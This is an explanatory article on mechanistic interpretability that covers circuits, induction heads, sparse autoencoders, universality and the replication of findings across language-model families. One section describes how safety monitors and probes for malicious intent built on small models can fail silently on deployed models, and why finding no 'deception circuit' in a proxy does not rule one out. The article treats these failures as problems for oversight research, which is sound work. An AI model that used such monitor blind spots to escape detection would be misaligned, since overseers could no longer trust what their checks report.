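# Comparing interpretability findings across model families: replication, generalisation and the reporting of negative results

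## What is a mechanistic finding, and what is a model family?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that explains what a neural network does by studying its internal parts. Researchers look for the components of a trained network behind a particular output and try to describe the steps from input to output in terms a person can follow. Early work dealt mostly with image models, but much current work concerns language models. Researchers hope that explaining these models' internals will help people predict how they behave on unfamiliar inputs and correct their errors.

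Most mechanistic findings come from one network or a handful of them. Researchers are usually interested in what these findings imply for larger models, models from other developers, or models of a different design. They have to test case by case whether a finding carries over, and they need defined terms to do so.

A mechanistic finding is a claim that some internal part or pattern of a model produces, carries or controls a given behaviour, such as "These three components copy the right name into the answer". A claim about behaviour alone, such as "The model gives the right name 80% of the time", is not a mechanistic finding.

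### One sentence through a transformer

The transformer is the standard design for language models. The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a mango to" is "Mary". *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes how a transformer computes this answer.

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector is the start of the residual stream, a running total at each token position to which every layer adds its output. The final vector is therefore a sum of contributions from all the components, and a researcher can ask how much each one pushed the prediction towards "Mary".

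A layer has two parts. The first consists of several attention heads, which carry information between positions. At the last word, "to", a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every position so far. The softmax function turns the resulting scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then adds a weighted sum of information from those positions to the residual stream at "to". The second part, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. The values between the two matrices are the neurons. Ignoring a normalisation step, the layer updates the residual stream x to x′ = x + Attention(x) and then to x″ = x′ + FeedForward(x′).

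After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at "to" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built a task from sentences like the one about the mango. Each of the 15 templates, filled with random names, places and objects, mentions two people and then repeats one of their names. The model has to supply the other name, which is the indirect object. The main measure is the logit difference, the score of the right name minus the score of the repeated one. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads, averaged a difference of 3.56 over 100,000 sentences and ranked the right name above the repeated one 99.3% of the time.

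Wang and colleagues' explanation is a circuit, a set of connected model components said to carry out a task. Their circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, grouped into seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this information on, so that later heads give less weight to "John". Name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

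Researchers test a circuit by ablation, which means removing or neutralising a component and seeing what the model loses. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found this noisy, so they substituted the component's average output over sentences with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who was repeated. When they ablated everything outside the circuit this way, its 26 heads kept 87% of the original logit difference. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that changing the replacement output can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits.

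Activation patching replaces an internal activation with one from another run and measures the effect on the output. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, inserting one feed-forward output from a run on "Paris is in" into a run on "Rome is in" changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". Wang and colleagues traced their circuit backwards from the output with a refinement that restricts the replacement to chosen paths through the network.

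The same study shows that results can be hard to interpret even in the model where they were found. When the researchers ablated all three name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, previously doing something else, took over the copying. An ablation that changes little therefore does not prove that a component was idle, which matters when reporting negative results. The circuit is a good but incomplete account of GPT-2 small, since a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently, by as much as 87% of the original logit difference.

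### Induction heads

The induction head is a simpler and more general mechanism. If a text contains token A followed by token B, and A then occurs again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat". The mechanism uses two heads in different layers. The earlier head copies information about each token into the position after it, so the position of "sat" contains information about "cat". When "cat" occurs again, the later head matches it to that information, attends to "sat" and copies it.

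Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, defined these heads by a test that anyone can run on another transformer. They fed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens and checked whether the head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). They used random tokens so that the model could not rely on memorised common phrases.

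Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and made a second, much larger claim that induction heads might account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. Their evidence for this claim was causal for small models but mainly correlational for large ones, and Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, notes that the role of these heads is still debated. The two claims need separate tests in any new model, because a head can pass the random-token test but contribute little to in-context learning. Induction heads can also have unexpected roles, such as helping to signal the position of the first "John" in the indirect-object circuit.

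### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

Circuits are claims about components. A second group of methods, which Ferrando and colleagues also describe, looks for concepts in the activations themselves.

A probe is a simple classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations. To build one for sentiment, a researcher collects activations from positive and negative sentences and trains the classifier to separate them. High accuracy shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but not that the model uses it.

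A steering vector is a direction that a researcher adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour. For instance, subtracting a multiple of a "positive sentiment" direction can make a model write negative text. Because steering is an intervention, it gives causal evidence, whereas a probe gives only a correlation.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers use SAEs because they suspect that models store more concepts than their activation vectors have dimensions, which would explain why single neurons often respond to unrelated things. Training minimises ‖z − ẑ‖² + α‖h‖₁, where z is the original activation, ẑ is the reconstruction and h is the list of feature strengths. The second term penalises using many features at once, and α sets the size of that penalty.

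### Instances, families and architectures

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, initial weights and training data. Changing any of them produces a different instance. Every experiment described so far was run on particular instances, so "GPT-2 small does this" is strictly a statement about one set of weights.

"Model family" is a looser term. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) use it for a collection of models released by one provider. Models in a family usually share features such as the pre-training method, but differ in size or in whether the developer also trained them to follow instructions. The study's sample covers Gemma 2, Llama 3, OLMo 2, Pythia and Qwen2.5.

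Architecture is the design of the network, as distinct from its weights and data. Public models differ in at least five ways that matter to interpretability.

| Design choice | Variants, with examples | Consequence for a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Position encoding | Position vector added to the input (GPT-2 small); rotary encoding, applied to queries and keys inside the heads (Pythia) | With rotary encoding, the residual stream starts without a position vector that a circuit could copy |
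| Keys and values | Separate for each head, "multi-head" (GPT-2 small); shared by groups of heads, "grouped-query" (Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B) | Ablating one shared set affects several heads |
| Order within a layer | Attention first, then feed-forward (GPT-2 small); both in parallel (Pythia) | In a parallel layer, the feed-forward part cannot use what attention has just added |
| Feed-forward part | Dense (Llama 3.1); mixture of experts (Mixtral 8×7B) | A neuron is active only for tokens that reach its expert |
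| Link between positions | Attention (Llama 3.1); state-space (Falcon Mamba); hybrid (Granite-4.0-H-Micro) | Without attention there are no heads to look for |

The entries for Pythia follow *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), and those for Llama and Mistral follow the model descriptions in *HEAD-QA v2* (2025), a paper on a medical benchmark. In a mixture of experts, a router sends each token to a few of several feed-forward networks, called experts. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) lists Mixtral 8×7B with 46.7 billion parameters, of which 12.9 billion are active for any one token, because the router picks two of the eight experts.

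State-space models depart furthest from the sentence walked through above. They fold the preceding text into a running state of bounded size, so past tokens are not kept as separate entries that a head could attend to (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026, *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*). Mamba is the best-known design, and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) lists Falcon Mamba among the open models without attention. Hybrids alternate attention with Mamba or other recurrent layers. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (Bandarkar, Hu and colleagues, 2026) calls hybridisation the leading approach among state-of-the-art open-weight models. In Granite-4.0-H-Micro, only 4 of 40 layers have full attention.

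The row on position encoding is directly relevant to the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads rely more on the position of the first "John" than on the name itself. They suspected this information comes from the position vectors GPT-2 adds at the input, but did not have time to check. If they were right, a model with rotary encoding has to get the position some other way, and a different circuit could produce the same behaviour.

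### What else differs between families

Model families differ visibly in architecture, but their training data usually differs too. Pythia was designed largely to keep training data constant. Its developers trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same public text in the same order, so a difference between two sizes cannot come from the training data.

Tokenizers also differ, which can invalidate a test. The indirect-object task relies on names that are a single token in GPT-2. If another tokenizer splits a name in two, the heads are tested on a different problem. The differences become large outside English. Bandarkar and colleagues estimate that text in Yoruba takes 2.6 times as many tokens as English with the Qwen3.5 tokenizer, and that OLMo's English-centred tokenizer inflates the token count tenfold for some non-Latin scripts.

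Models also differ in post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Four of the five families that Trott, Taylor and colleagues sampled come in base and instruction-tuned versions, but Pythia comes only as base models. Comparing an instruction-tuned Llama with a Pythia therefore involves at least two differences, model family and post-training.

It is hard to find pairs of models that differ in only one respect. Bandarkar and colleagues chose four pairs to try to isolate the effect of hybrid attention. In the Qwen pair, the hybrid is nine months newer, and it is unknown how the two models' training is related. OLMo-Hybrid and OLMo-3 are a properly controlled pair, both trained from scratch with the same data recipe, but their developers had excluded multilingual text, which made them the least useful pair for studying multilingual processing.

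### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means rerunning the same analysis on the same model to see whether the reported result appears. It catches coding errors and lucky samples, but it can only confirm a fact about that model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) is a partial example. It tests GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task and reports 79.7% accuracy, close to the expected 80%, but it doesn't test the circuit. Its accuracy is probably lower than the 99.3% above because of the scoring, since the model can rank "Mary" above "John" and still rank "the" above both. A reproduction has to use the same measure as well as the same model.

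Reproduction is sometimes impossible because the original model is no longer available. Trott, Taylor and colleagues revisited a study of whether a language model tracks what a character in a story believes, but that study had used a single closed OpenAI model, which has since been withdrawn. They could only replicate the study, meaning test the same claim in models where nobody had yet found the effect. Of 41 open-weight models, 14 showed it. This work examined behaviour, but the same problem arises for mechanistic findings in closed or discontinued models.

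The smallest replication uses another seed, meaning a model with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. Trott used nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. There is no reason to expect a given function to appear in the same numbered head each time, so the replicator has to search for heads by what they do. A finding that holds across seeds doesn't depend on one set of starting weights, though it may still depend on the training data or architecture.

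Replication at another size tests a finding in a larger or smaller model from the same family. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a clean case, in which all the induction heads were ablated in models of 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on a task of predicting artificial token sequences. The two smaller models fell to chance. The largest got much worse but stayed above chance, so the finding held there in a weaker form, and something besides induction heads was presumably helping. Ablating an equal number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect in any of the models. Wang and colleagues took a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium and found a more ambiguous result. A small set of heads again drove the output directly, but not all of them attended to the two names.

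Models of different sizes in the same family can also differ in shape. Pythia's 410-million-parameter model has 24 layers of 16 attention heads, while its one-billion-parameter model is wider but has 16 layers of 8 heads. A claim about the tenth layer of one therefore has no obvious counterpart in the other.

Replication in another family is the most demanding test, since data, tokenizer, post-training and often architecture all change together. Success is therefore stronger evidence, and it is the kind most needed to support universality, the hypothesis that different networks learn the same features and circuits. Failure is harder to interpret, because any of the changes could be responsible. The amount of change also depends on which families are compared. Tan and colleagues catalogued 59 model releases from 14 lineages up to September 2026 and found attention designs still diverse, but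 Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B have similar architectures, as the table above shows. Granite 4.0 contains both an attention-only model and a Mamba hybrid, so models within one family can differ more in architecture than Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B do.

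## What can a finding in one model say about other models?

How far a finding in one model applies to others depends on how similar trained networks are internally. The best-known conjecture about this similarity is the universality hypothesis.

### The universality hypothesis

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) stated the hypothesis that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They were studying image classifiers, and vision researchers already accepted that networks trained on natural photographs learn much the same first layer, made of Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges at a given angle. They argued that if first layers converge, later layers might too, and the recurring features might connect to one another in the same ways.

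Olah and colleagues' own evidence covered two low-level features. Curve detectors respond to curved edges in a particular orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps a network find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They found both in four image networks of different designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). They also saw low-level features recur in networks trained on photographs of places instead of the usual ImageNet pictures. They called this evidence anecdotal and said they couldn't tell whether such features were the rule or the exception. They stated the claim strongly on purpose, and compared it with three claims about cells that Theodor Schwann made in 1839, two of which survive and one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

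Earlier work had shown that different networks can develop highly correlated neurons. Olah and colleagues didn't think this proved that the networks had learned the same features, because different features can also correlate. A fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies, for example, would respond to many of the same pictures. For proof, they wanted researchers to characterise several features, show that those exact features form in many models, and then show that the same pattern of weights connects them in each model.

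Olah and colleagues also explained why universality matters for planning research. If every species had cells with completely different parts, biologists might give up on cells in general and study only those of a few important species. Interpretability researchers face a similar choice. If universality is true in the strongest sense, they can compile a "periodic table" of features and look for its entries in each new model. If it is mostly false, they have to concentrate on a handful of models that matter to society and, in the essay's words, "hope they stop changing every year". If the truth is somewhere in between, some lessons transfer and researchers have to learn the rest from scratch for each model. Olah and colleagues thought a negative answer would change which projects are worth doing but wouldn't end circuits research.

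The hypothesis was harder to test in language models. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series of interpretability research, attributed this to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. SAEs are meant to separate those concepts. The essay still predicted that researchers would find analogous structure once superposition no longer hid it.

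An apparent counterexample to universality came from a much smaller problem, modular addition, which is the arithmetic of a clock face. Zhong and colleagues claimed in 2023 that networks trained on exactly the same sums had learned entirely different circuits. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) raises the concern that if tiny networks can do this, a large language model might contain several unrelated circuits for a single task. The paper then argues against the counterexample by deriving equations for the shapes that the networks' activations trace out. It concludes that all the architectures it covers use the same class of shapes. This makes universality possible again for modular addition but is far from showing that it holds for language.

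Researchers disagree partly about what is supposed to be universal. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish weak universality, in which networks converge on the same algorithms but may encode them differently, from strong universality, in which the internal representations themselves converge on a shared form. They consider the weak version better supported, because similar attention patterns, features and circuits keep turning up across networks. Support for the strong version comes mostly from measures of similarity between two networks' representations, and they cite recent work that found these results fragile.

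*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is more optimistic, citing similar representations across random starting weights, network widths, architectures and training datasets, and even between vision and language models. *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes networks with drastically different designs and training that all match brain recordings about equally well. Some theorists infer that all these systems converge on one representation. But the same result would appear if the comparison were too coarse to distinguish the networks, so some caution seems right when comparing models with each other, too.

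*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes a more exact proposal, that two training runs learn the same features up to a rotation. The residual stream has no built-in axes, so rotating all of a network's internal directions and adjusting its weights to match would leave its computation unchanged. Models trained from two seeds might therefore represent positive sentiment along different directions, but a single rotation would line up all their features. If this is right, tools that work on activations, such as probes and steering vectors, should transfer better than claims about particular components or weights, once a researcher has corrected for the rotation. The supporting data come from a toy transformer and Pythia-70m, and don't show that a rotation would also line up two model families with different training data and design.

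### Trott's argument from samples

Trott's argument for replication concerns what currently justifies assuming that a finding extends to models nobody has examined. The argument doesn't depend on whether universality is true.

1. Interpretability research mostly seeks general claims. Trott calls this aim nomothetic, as opposed to idiographic work, which describes an individual case for its own sake.
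2. Researchers study samples. Nobody can examine every possible language model, so each study covers one instance or a few.
3. Inference from a sample requires a defined population and a sample that represents it. The field has neither.

It follows that a study of GPT-2 does not, by itself, give grounds for saying which other models contain the same circuit.

*Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* (Trott) illustrates the first premise with an invented case. A researcher reports two "noun phrase heads" in layer 4 of Pythia-14m, which attach "quick" and "brown" to "fox". Taken literally, the result describes only two heads in one very small network, and few people need to know that. It becomes interesting if it implies that retrained copies, larger models or models of other languages also contain such heads. These are separate claims, and the experiment tested none of them.

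The second premise is hard to dispute, so the argument depends mostly on the third. A pollster can define a population as the adults of one country and draw names from it, but the population of language models would include every combination of architecture, starting weights and training data, most of which nobody will ever build. Cognitive science has a milder version of this problem, because psychologists can identify the people their samples leave out. Those samples long contained too many English speakers from Western, industrialised countries, which undermines conclusions about people in general.

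The argument doesn't show that generalising is impossible. Every brain is unique too, but Trott points out that neuroscientists still generalise because they have working assumptions about what makes cells in two animals the same type, such as similar gene expression or connections. Researchers can also generalise without a large sample if they have a reason to expect the mechanism in other models. Trott considers induction heads good candidates for generalisation partly because keeping track of earlier token sequences helps with predicting the next token, which language models are trained to do. Researchers still need to test the prediction that models nobody has examined will also have induction heads.

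### The models researchers actually study

Public language models are a convenience sample, meaning researchers study what they can get. Trott notes that developers release models to serve particular commercial or research interests, and few have tried to cover the range of possible designs. Most releases also lack the extra seeds and intermediate training checkpoints that controlled comparisons need. Limited computing power narrows the choice further. Trott, for example, ran his experiments on a 2022 laptop, with models of at most 410 million parameters.

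Pythia and OLMo 2 partly remedy this, because their developers published much more of the training process. Trott argues that the question is no less important even if the shortage of suitable models makes it hard to investigate, and that no single study has to vary everything. For example, comparing where heads are located in finished models doesn't require training checkpoints.

The models studied also span few architectures. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported that the vast majority of work had covered three broad groups: convolutional image models, BERT-based text models and GPT-based text models. They argued that because transformers dominate, researchers generally don't separate observations specific to transformers from general ones. They also treated it as two separate open questions whether methods transfer between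 models and whether conclusions do.

In a 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe much the same concentration. Researchers have adapted methods including steering vectors, knowledge editing and circuit analysis to Mamba and to RWKV, another design without standard attention, with varying success. The survey reports only initial results suggesting that several findings about transformers reflect more general properties of neural networks.

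The survey's own proposal for judging interpretability work leaves out cross-model testing. Its five dimensions are faithful attribution, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. Stability covers random seeds, small changes of settings and paraphrased inputs, but none of the five covers replication in a second model, and the recommended protocol begins with the choice of a model. A finding could therefore do well on all five dimensions and still be true of only one network.

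### What depends on the answer

Safety monitoring is the most practical reason to care about whether findings generalise across models. Suppose a team trains a probe for malicious intent on a small open model and wants the same protection for a deployed model from another developer. The deployed model has different activations, so the team has to train a new probe. But the team still relies on conclusions from the small model, such as that one direction captures malicious intent and that the middle layers are the place to look for it.

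If those conclusions are wrong for the deployed model, there may be no warning. Barez and colleagues describe such failures as silent, since a steering vector that has lost its effect doesn't raise an error and a monitor built on SAE features can miss a dangerous activation without any outward sign. Their examples concern unfamiliar inputs, such as new slang that a vector against toxic language fails to cover. Moving to a different model adds another source of failure. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues more generally that methods succeed locally and fail in deployment when the evidence and the claim concern different questions. That mismatch arises here because evidence about the open model is used to support a claim about the deployed one.

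Applying reassuring results to other models takes even more care. Researchers train proxy models, such as SAEs, to imitate part of a target model in a more readable form. Barez and colleagues warn that finding no "deception circuit" in the proxy doesn't show that the target has none, since two networks can produce the same output through different algorithms. This warning should apply more strongly when a small open model stands in for a large closed one, because the small model wasn't trained to imitate the large one's internals.

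It is also unclear whether findings from today's models will hold in future ones. Many recent language models use mixture-of-experts layers, which complicate activation patching. Barez and colleagues explain that a patched activation can change which experts later layers select, so the measured effect combines the effects of the activation and the rerouting. Much current work measures behaviour by the next token, as the logit difference in the indirect-object task does. Such measures don't carry over directly to diffusion-based language models, which fill in several positions at once. Sharkey and colleagues expect future frontier models to handle several kinds of data by default and think they may use other architectures. Findings that hold across current designs are more likely to hold in future models, though this isn't guaranteed.

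Replication also helps to explain a finding. A pattern in one model may come from the task, the architecture or an accident of one training run, and data from that model alone can't distinguish these causes. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examines attention heads that help Pythia models work out which sense of an ambiguous word applies. When the researchers repeated the analysis across seeds of Pythia-14M, the ability developed along much the same course each time, but the layer containing the key heads varied. A paper on one seed could have reported that layer as part of the mechanism. The researchers also repeated the full analysis in Pythia-410M and left other model families to future work.

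Comparisons across architectures can rule out more explanations for a pattern. If the pattern also appears in a network without attention, attention can't be what produces it, and the task or the training data becomes a more likely source. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* suggests that if networks mostly reflect the structure of their data, researchers who study networks may ultimately be studying the data.

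### The case for studying one model

One objection is that a single deployed model may be the only one that matters. If a great many people rely on one system, an accurate account of it is valuable even if it applies to no other. Trott accepts that generalisability is no concern for purely idiographic work, which aims only to describe a particular model. He replies that most interpretability work isn't idiographic, and that the field's task would be far easier if findings held for nearly all models.

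This reply is a fair description of the field, but it doesn't apply to a developer auditing its own product. The objection holds for that developer, at least until the next release, when the developer has to start the audit again unless some of the earlier findings carry over. Few other people are in that position. Outside researchers usually can't inspect a closed model's weights, so they work on open models and have to argue from those to the closed one.

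A more serious challenge is that if software could analyse every new model from scratch, nobody would need to guess what an unexamined model contains. Trott replies that a theory of generalisability would itself be a sign of scientific progress, because it would specify what makes two models alike. Trott also argues that nobody could compare a large number of results on individual models without a shared vocabulary. Both replies seem right, but someone who only wants to know whether the next model is safe, rather than to understand models in general, could accept them and still prefer the software.

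Barez and colleagues raise more practical doubts. Training cross-layer transcoders, relatives of SAEs that trace features through several layers, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model of nine billion parameters, and they consider it intractable at present for frontier models. They also cite tests of automated agents that investigate other models. Access to activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words, gave the agents no clear advantage over reading transcripts. Both problems may ease if training comes to need less compute and the tools improve.

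A more lasting difficulty is that researchers develop automated tools on particular models too. A program that ranks attention heads can't be used on a pure state-space model, which has none, and one that relies on patching can give misleading results on a mixture of experts. Researchers have to show that a tool works on a new design before trusting its output. So although automation reduces the need to generalise findings, it makes knowing whether methods transfer more important.

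There is also a good case that studying one model closely teaches more than surveying many. Olah and colleagues gave seven lines of evidence that the curve detectors in InceptionV1 really detect curves. For one, they set the weights by hand according to their own explanation, and the resulting detectors behaved much like the originals. Without an account this detailed, a researcher searching a second network could easily mistake a correlated feature for the one they were looking for.

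Explanations of very small networks can also be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe an example. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how networks learn group operations, a class of algebra problems that includes modular addition. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and offered another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete and proposed a framework that covers the two. Testing the 2023 explanation in dozens of similar networks might not have revealed its gaps.

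Close study of one network can't show which of its details are accidental. Barez and colleagues warn that if only weak universality holds, even a complete understanding of one model may fail to generalise. Close study of one model is most useful to other researchers when it produces a claim precise enough to test easily in other models. Olsson and colleagues' random-token test for induction heads is a good example.

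## When do two models have the same mechanism?

To test a mechanistic finding in a second model, a researcher first has to decide what would count as finding it there. Attention heads can't be matched by number, because their order within a layer is arbitrary. Suppose head 3 in layer 5 of one model copies names. The model adds up the outputs of the heads in a layer, so swapping head 3 with head 7, along with their weights, would leave every prediction unchanged. A researcher therefore has to search for heads by function, even when the two models differ only in their random seed. The order of the neurons in a feed-forward layer and of the features in an SAE's dictionary is just as arbitrary. Layer numbers are more informative, because later layers build on earlier ones, but only between models of similar depth.

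### Five kinds of correspondence

Neuroscientists match cells across animals by shared traits. Trott similarly proposes five axes along which the components of two models might correspond. The sample claims below apply these axes to induction heads.

| Axis | What corresponds | Sample claim |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | What the component does | Both models have heads that pass the random-token test for induction |
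| Developmental | When it forms in training | The heads appear after about two billion tokens in both models |
| Positional | Where it is, in absolute or relative terms | The heads are about halfway up the layers in both models |
| Relational | How it interacts with other components | In both models the heads use the output of a head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | Its geometry in weight space or activation space | The heads' weights occupy the same region of weight space in both models |

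Two circuits can match on one axis and differ on another, so the claim "Model B has the same circuit" is incomplete unless it names the axis. Trott thinks function is probably the only axis on which circuits strictly need to match for us to say they do the same thing. Matches on the other axes add confidence, and mismatches can also be informative, for instance if a circuit consistently forms later in smaller models. In his assessment, earlier studies support the case for induction heads on every axis except the configurational one.

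### When and where previous-token heads form

Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on a very simple component, the previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one just before it. He measured how strongly a head h does this in a sentence of n tokens as

R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n,

where A_h(i, j) is the share of its attention that the head at token i gives to token j. The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. A score of 0.8 means that 80% of the head's attention goes, on average, to the preceding token.

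He ran sentences from ten English stories through nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), at 16 points in training, and tracked the highest score in each model. The heads formed at nearly the same time in all 36 models. Attention to the previous token rose sharply at around training step 1,000, after roughly two billion tokens, and a single curve fitted to all the models explained 95% of the variation. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the rise started slightly earlier, was steeper and reached a higher peak.

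The location of the heads was much less consistent across models. In the smallest model, they tended to appear in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, there was only some evidence of a peak in the middle layers. The positional results also changed when Trott tried other ways of scoring the heads, while the developmental results stayed the same.

The agreement on timing is probably less striking than the correlations suggest. Any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same step will correlate highly, and few of the 16 checkpoints fall after step 1,000. All 36 models were also trained on the same data, which may have helped to set the timing. Trott acknowledges that he measured only where the heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions, so the study leaves the functional axis untested.

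### Comparing activations

Previous-token heads are easy to recognise because they have a simple definition. For components without one, researchers often compare activations. The simplest measure is activation correlation, in which a researcher runs the same text through both models, records how strongly a neuron or SAE feature in each model responds at each token, and correlates the two lists of numbers. Researchers have also used this method to search for individual neurons that recur across models. The lists only line up if both models split the text into the same tokens. A high correlation also may not mean that two features are the same because, as Olah and colleagues pointed out, different features can respond to much the same inputs.

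Similarity indices compare whole layers. Let X hold model A's activations, with one row per prompt, and let Y hold model B's activations for the same prompts, both shifted so that every column averages zero. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and stays the same if either model's activations are rotated. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) first discards the directions in which activations vary little. It then finds the linear combinations, one from each model, that correlate most strongly, and averages those correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) works out the distance between every two items within each model and then correlates the two sets of distances.

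These scores need to be compared with a chance level, which usually isn't zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that the chance level of CKA is of the order of d/n, where d is the number of dimensions and n the number of prompts. Two sets of pure noise with 1,000 dimensions, compared over 10,000 prompts, would score about 0.09. Depth adds a second bias, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two six-layer models have 36 pairs of layers and two 40-layer models have 1,600, so the deeper models have far more chances of a high score by luck. Larger models can therefore look more alike just because they are larger.

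Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling one model's prompts, which pairs each row of X with the wrong row of Y. They recompute the score for many shuffles and count only similarity above a threshold that shuffled scores rarely reach. If the original analysis reported the best pair of layers, they also take the best pair in every shuffle.

They used the correction to retest the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, a 2024 proposal that models converge on a shared representation as they grow, even when some process images and others text. The convergence in measures such as CKA largely disappeared. The models' representations still matched in which items were close neighbours, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. A similarity score that rises with model size is therefore weak evidence that larger models share mechanisms. Even a corrected score only compares what two layers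 represent, and later layers could use the same information differently.

### Fitting a map between two models

CKA scores stay the same when either model's activations are rotated. Researchers can instead fit a rotation, or some other transformation, that maps one model's activations to the other's. They also use such maps to transfer steering vectors and probes between models.

A two-dimensional example shows why a map may be necessary. Suppose model A represents positive sentiment as the direction (1, 0) and plural nouns as (0, 1). Model B represents the same features rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, so sentiment is (0, 1) and plural is (−1, 0). Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, so it is 0 for the two sentiment directions and 0 for the two plural directions. A's plural direction is identical to B's sentiment direction, so a researcher matching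 features by cosine similarity would pair two unrelated concepts.

Multiplying B's directions by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0) turns them back by 90 degrees. Sentiment becomes (1, 0), plural becomes (0, 1), and both correct pairs now have cosine 1. The second match is evidence because the plural directions could have failed to line up. A rotation in two dimensions has only one adjustable number, the angle, and the sentiment pair already fixes it.

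The same result would have been uninformative with a more flexible map. An unrestricted linear map in two dimensions has four adjustable numbers, and matching two pairs of directions gives exactly four equations. Such a map would have fitted perfectly whichever two directions A used, provided B's two weren't parallel.

The risk of overfitting the map grows with the size of the model. Pythia-70m's residual stream has 512 dimensions, so a linear map between two seeds has 262,144 parameters and can match up to 512 linearly independent activation vectors to any targets. A rotation has about half as many parameters and can't stretch or skew the space, which makes it harder to overfit, but researchers should still fit either map on some prompts and score it on others. Repeating the procedure with shuffled pairs and with an untrained network also helps. If these controls score as well as the real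 comparison, the score reflects the map's flexibility and is no evidence that the models share a mechanism.

In the extreme case, the map can be any function. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that, under mild assumptions, any circuit then counts as an implementation of a given algorithm. The claim that both models implement this algorithm then has no content.

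### Do sparse autoencoders find the same features?

SAE features look like better units of comparison than neurons, but two SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed. With a dictionary of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. If SAEs from two different models also shared only 30% of their features, the mismatch might therefore come from SAE training rather than from a difference between the models.

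The disagreement may matter less than it appears. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature is to have a similar counterpart in an independently trained SAE. The stable features accounted for most of the SAE's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features had little effect individually, but together they reflected low-dimensional structure that did recur. Two SAEs can represent the same subspace with different features, so comparing subspaces is fairer than comparing individual features.

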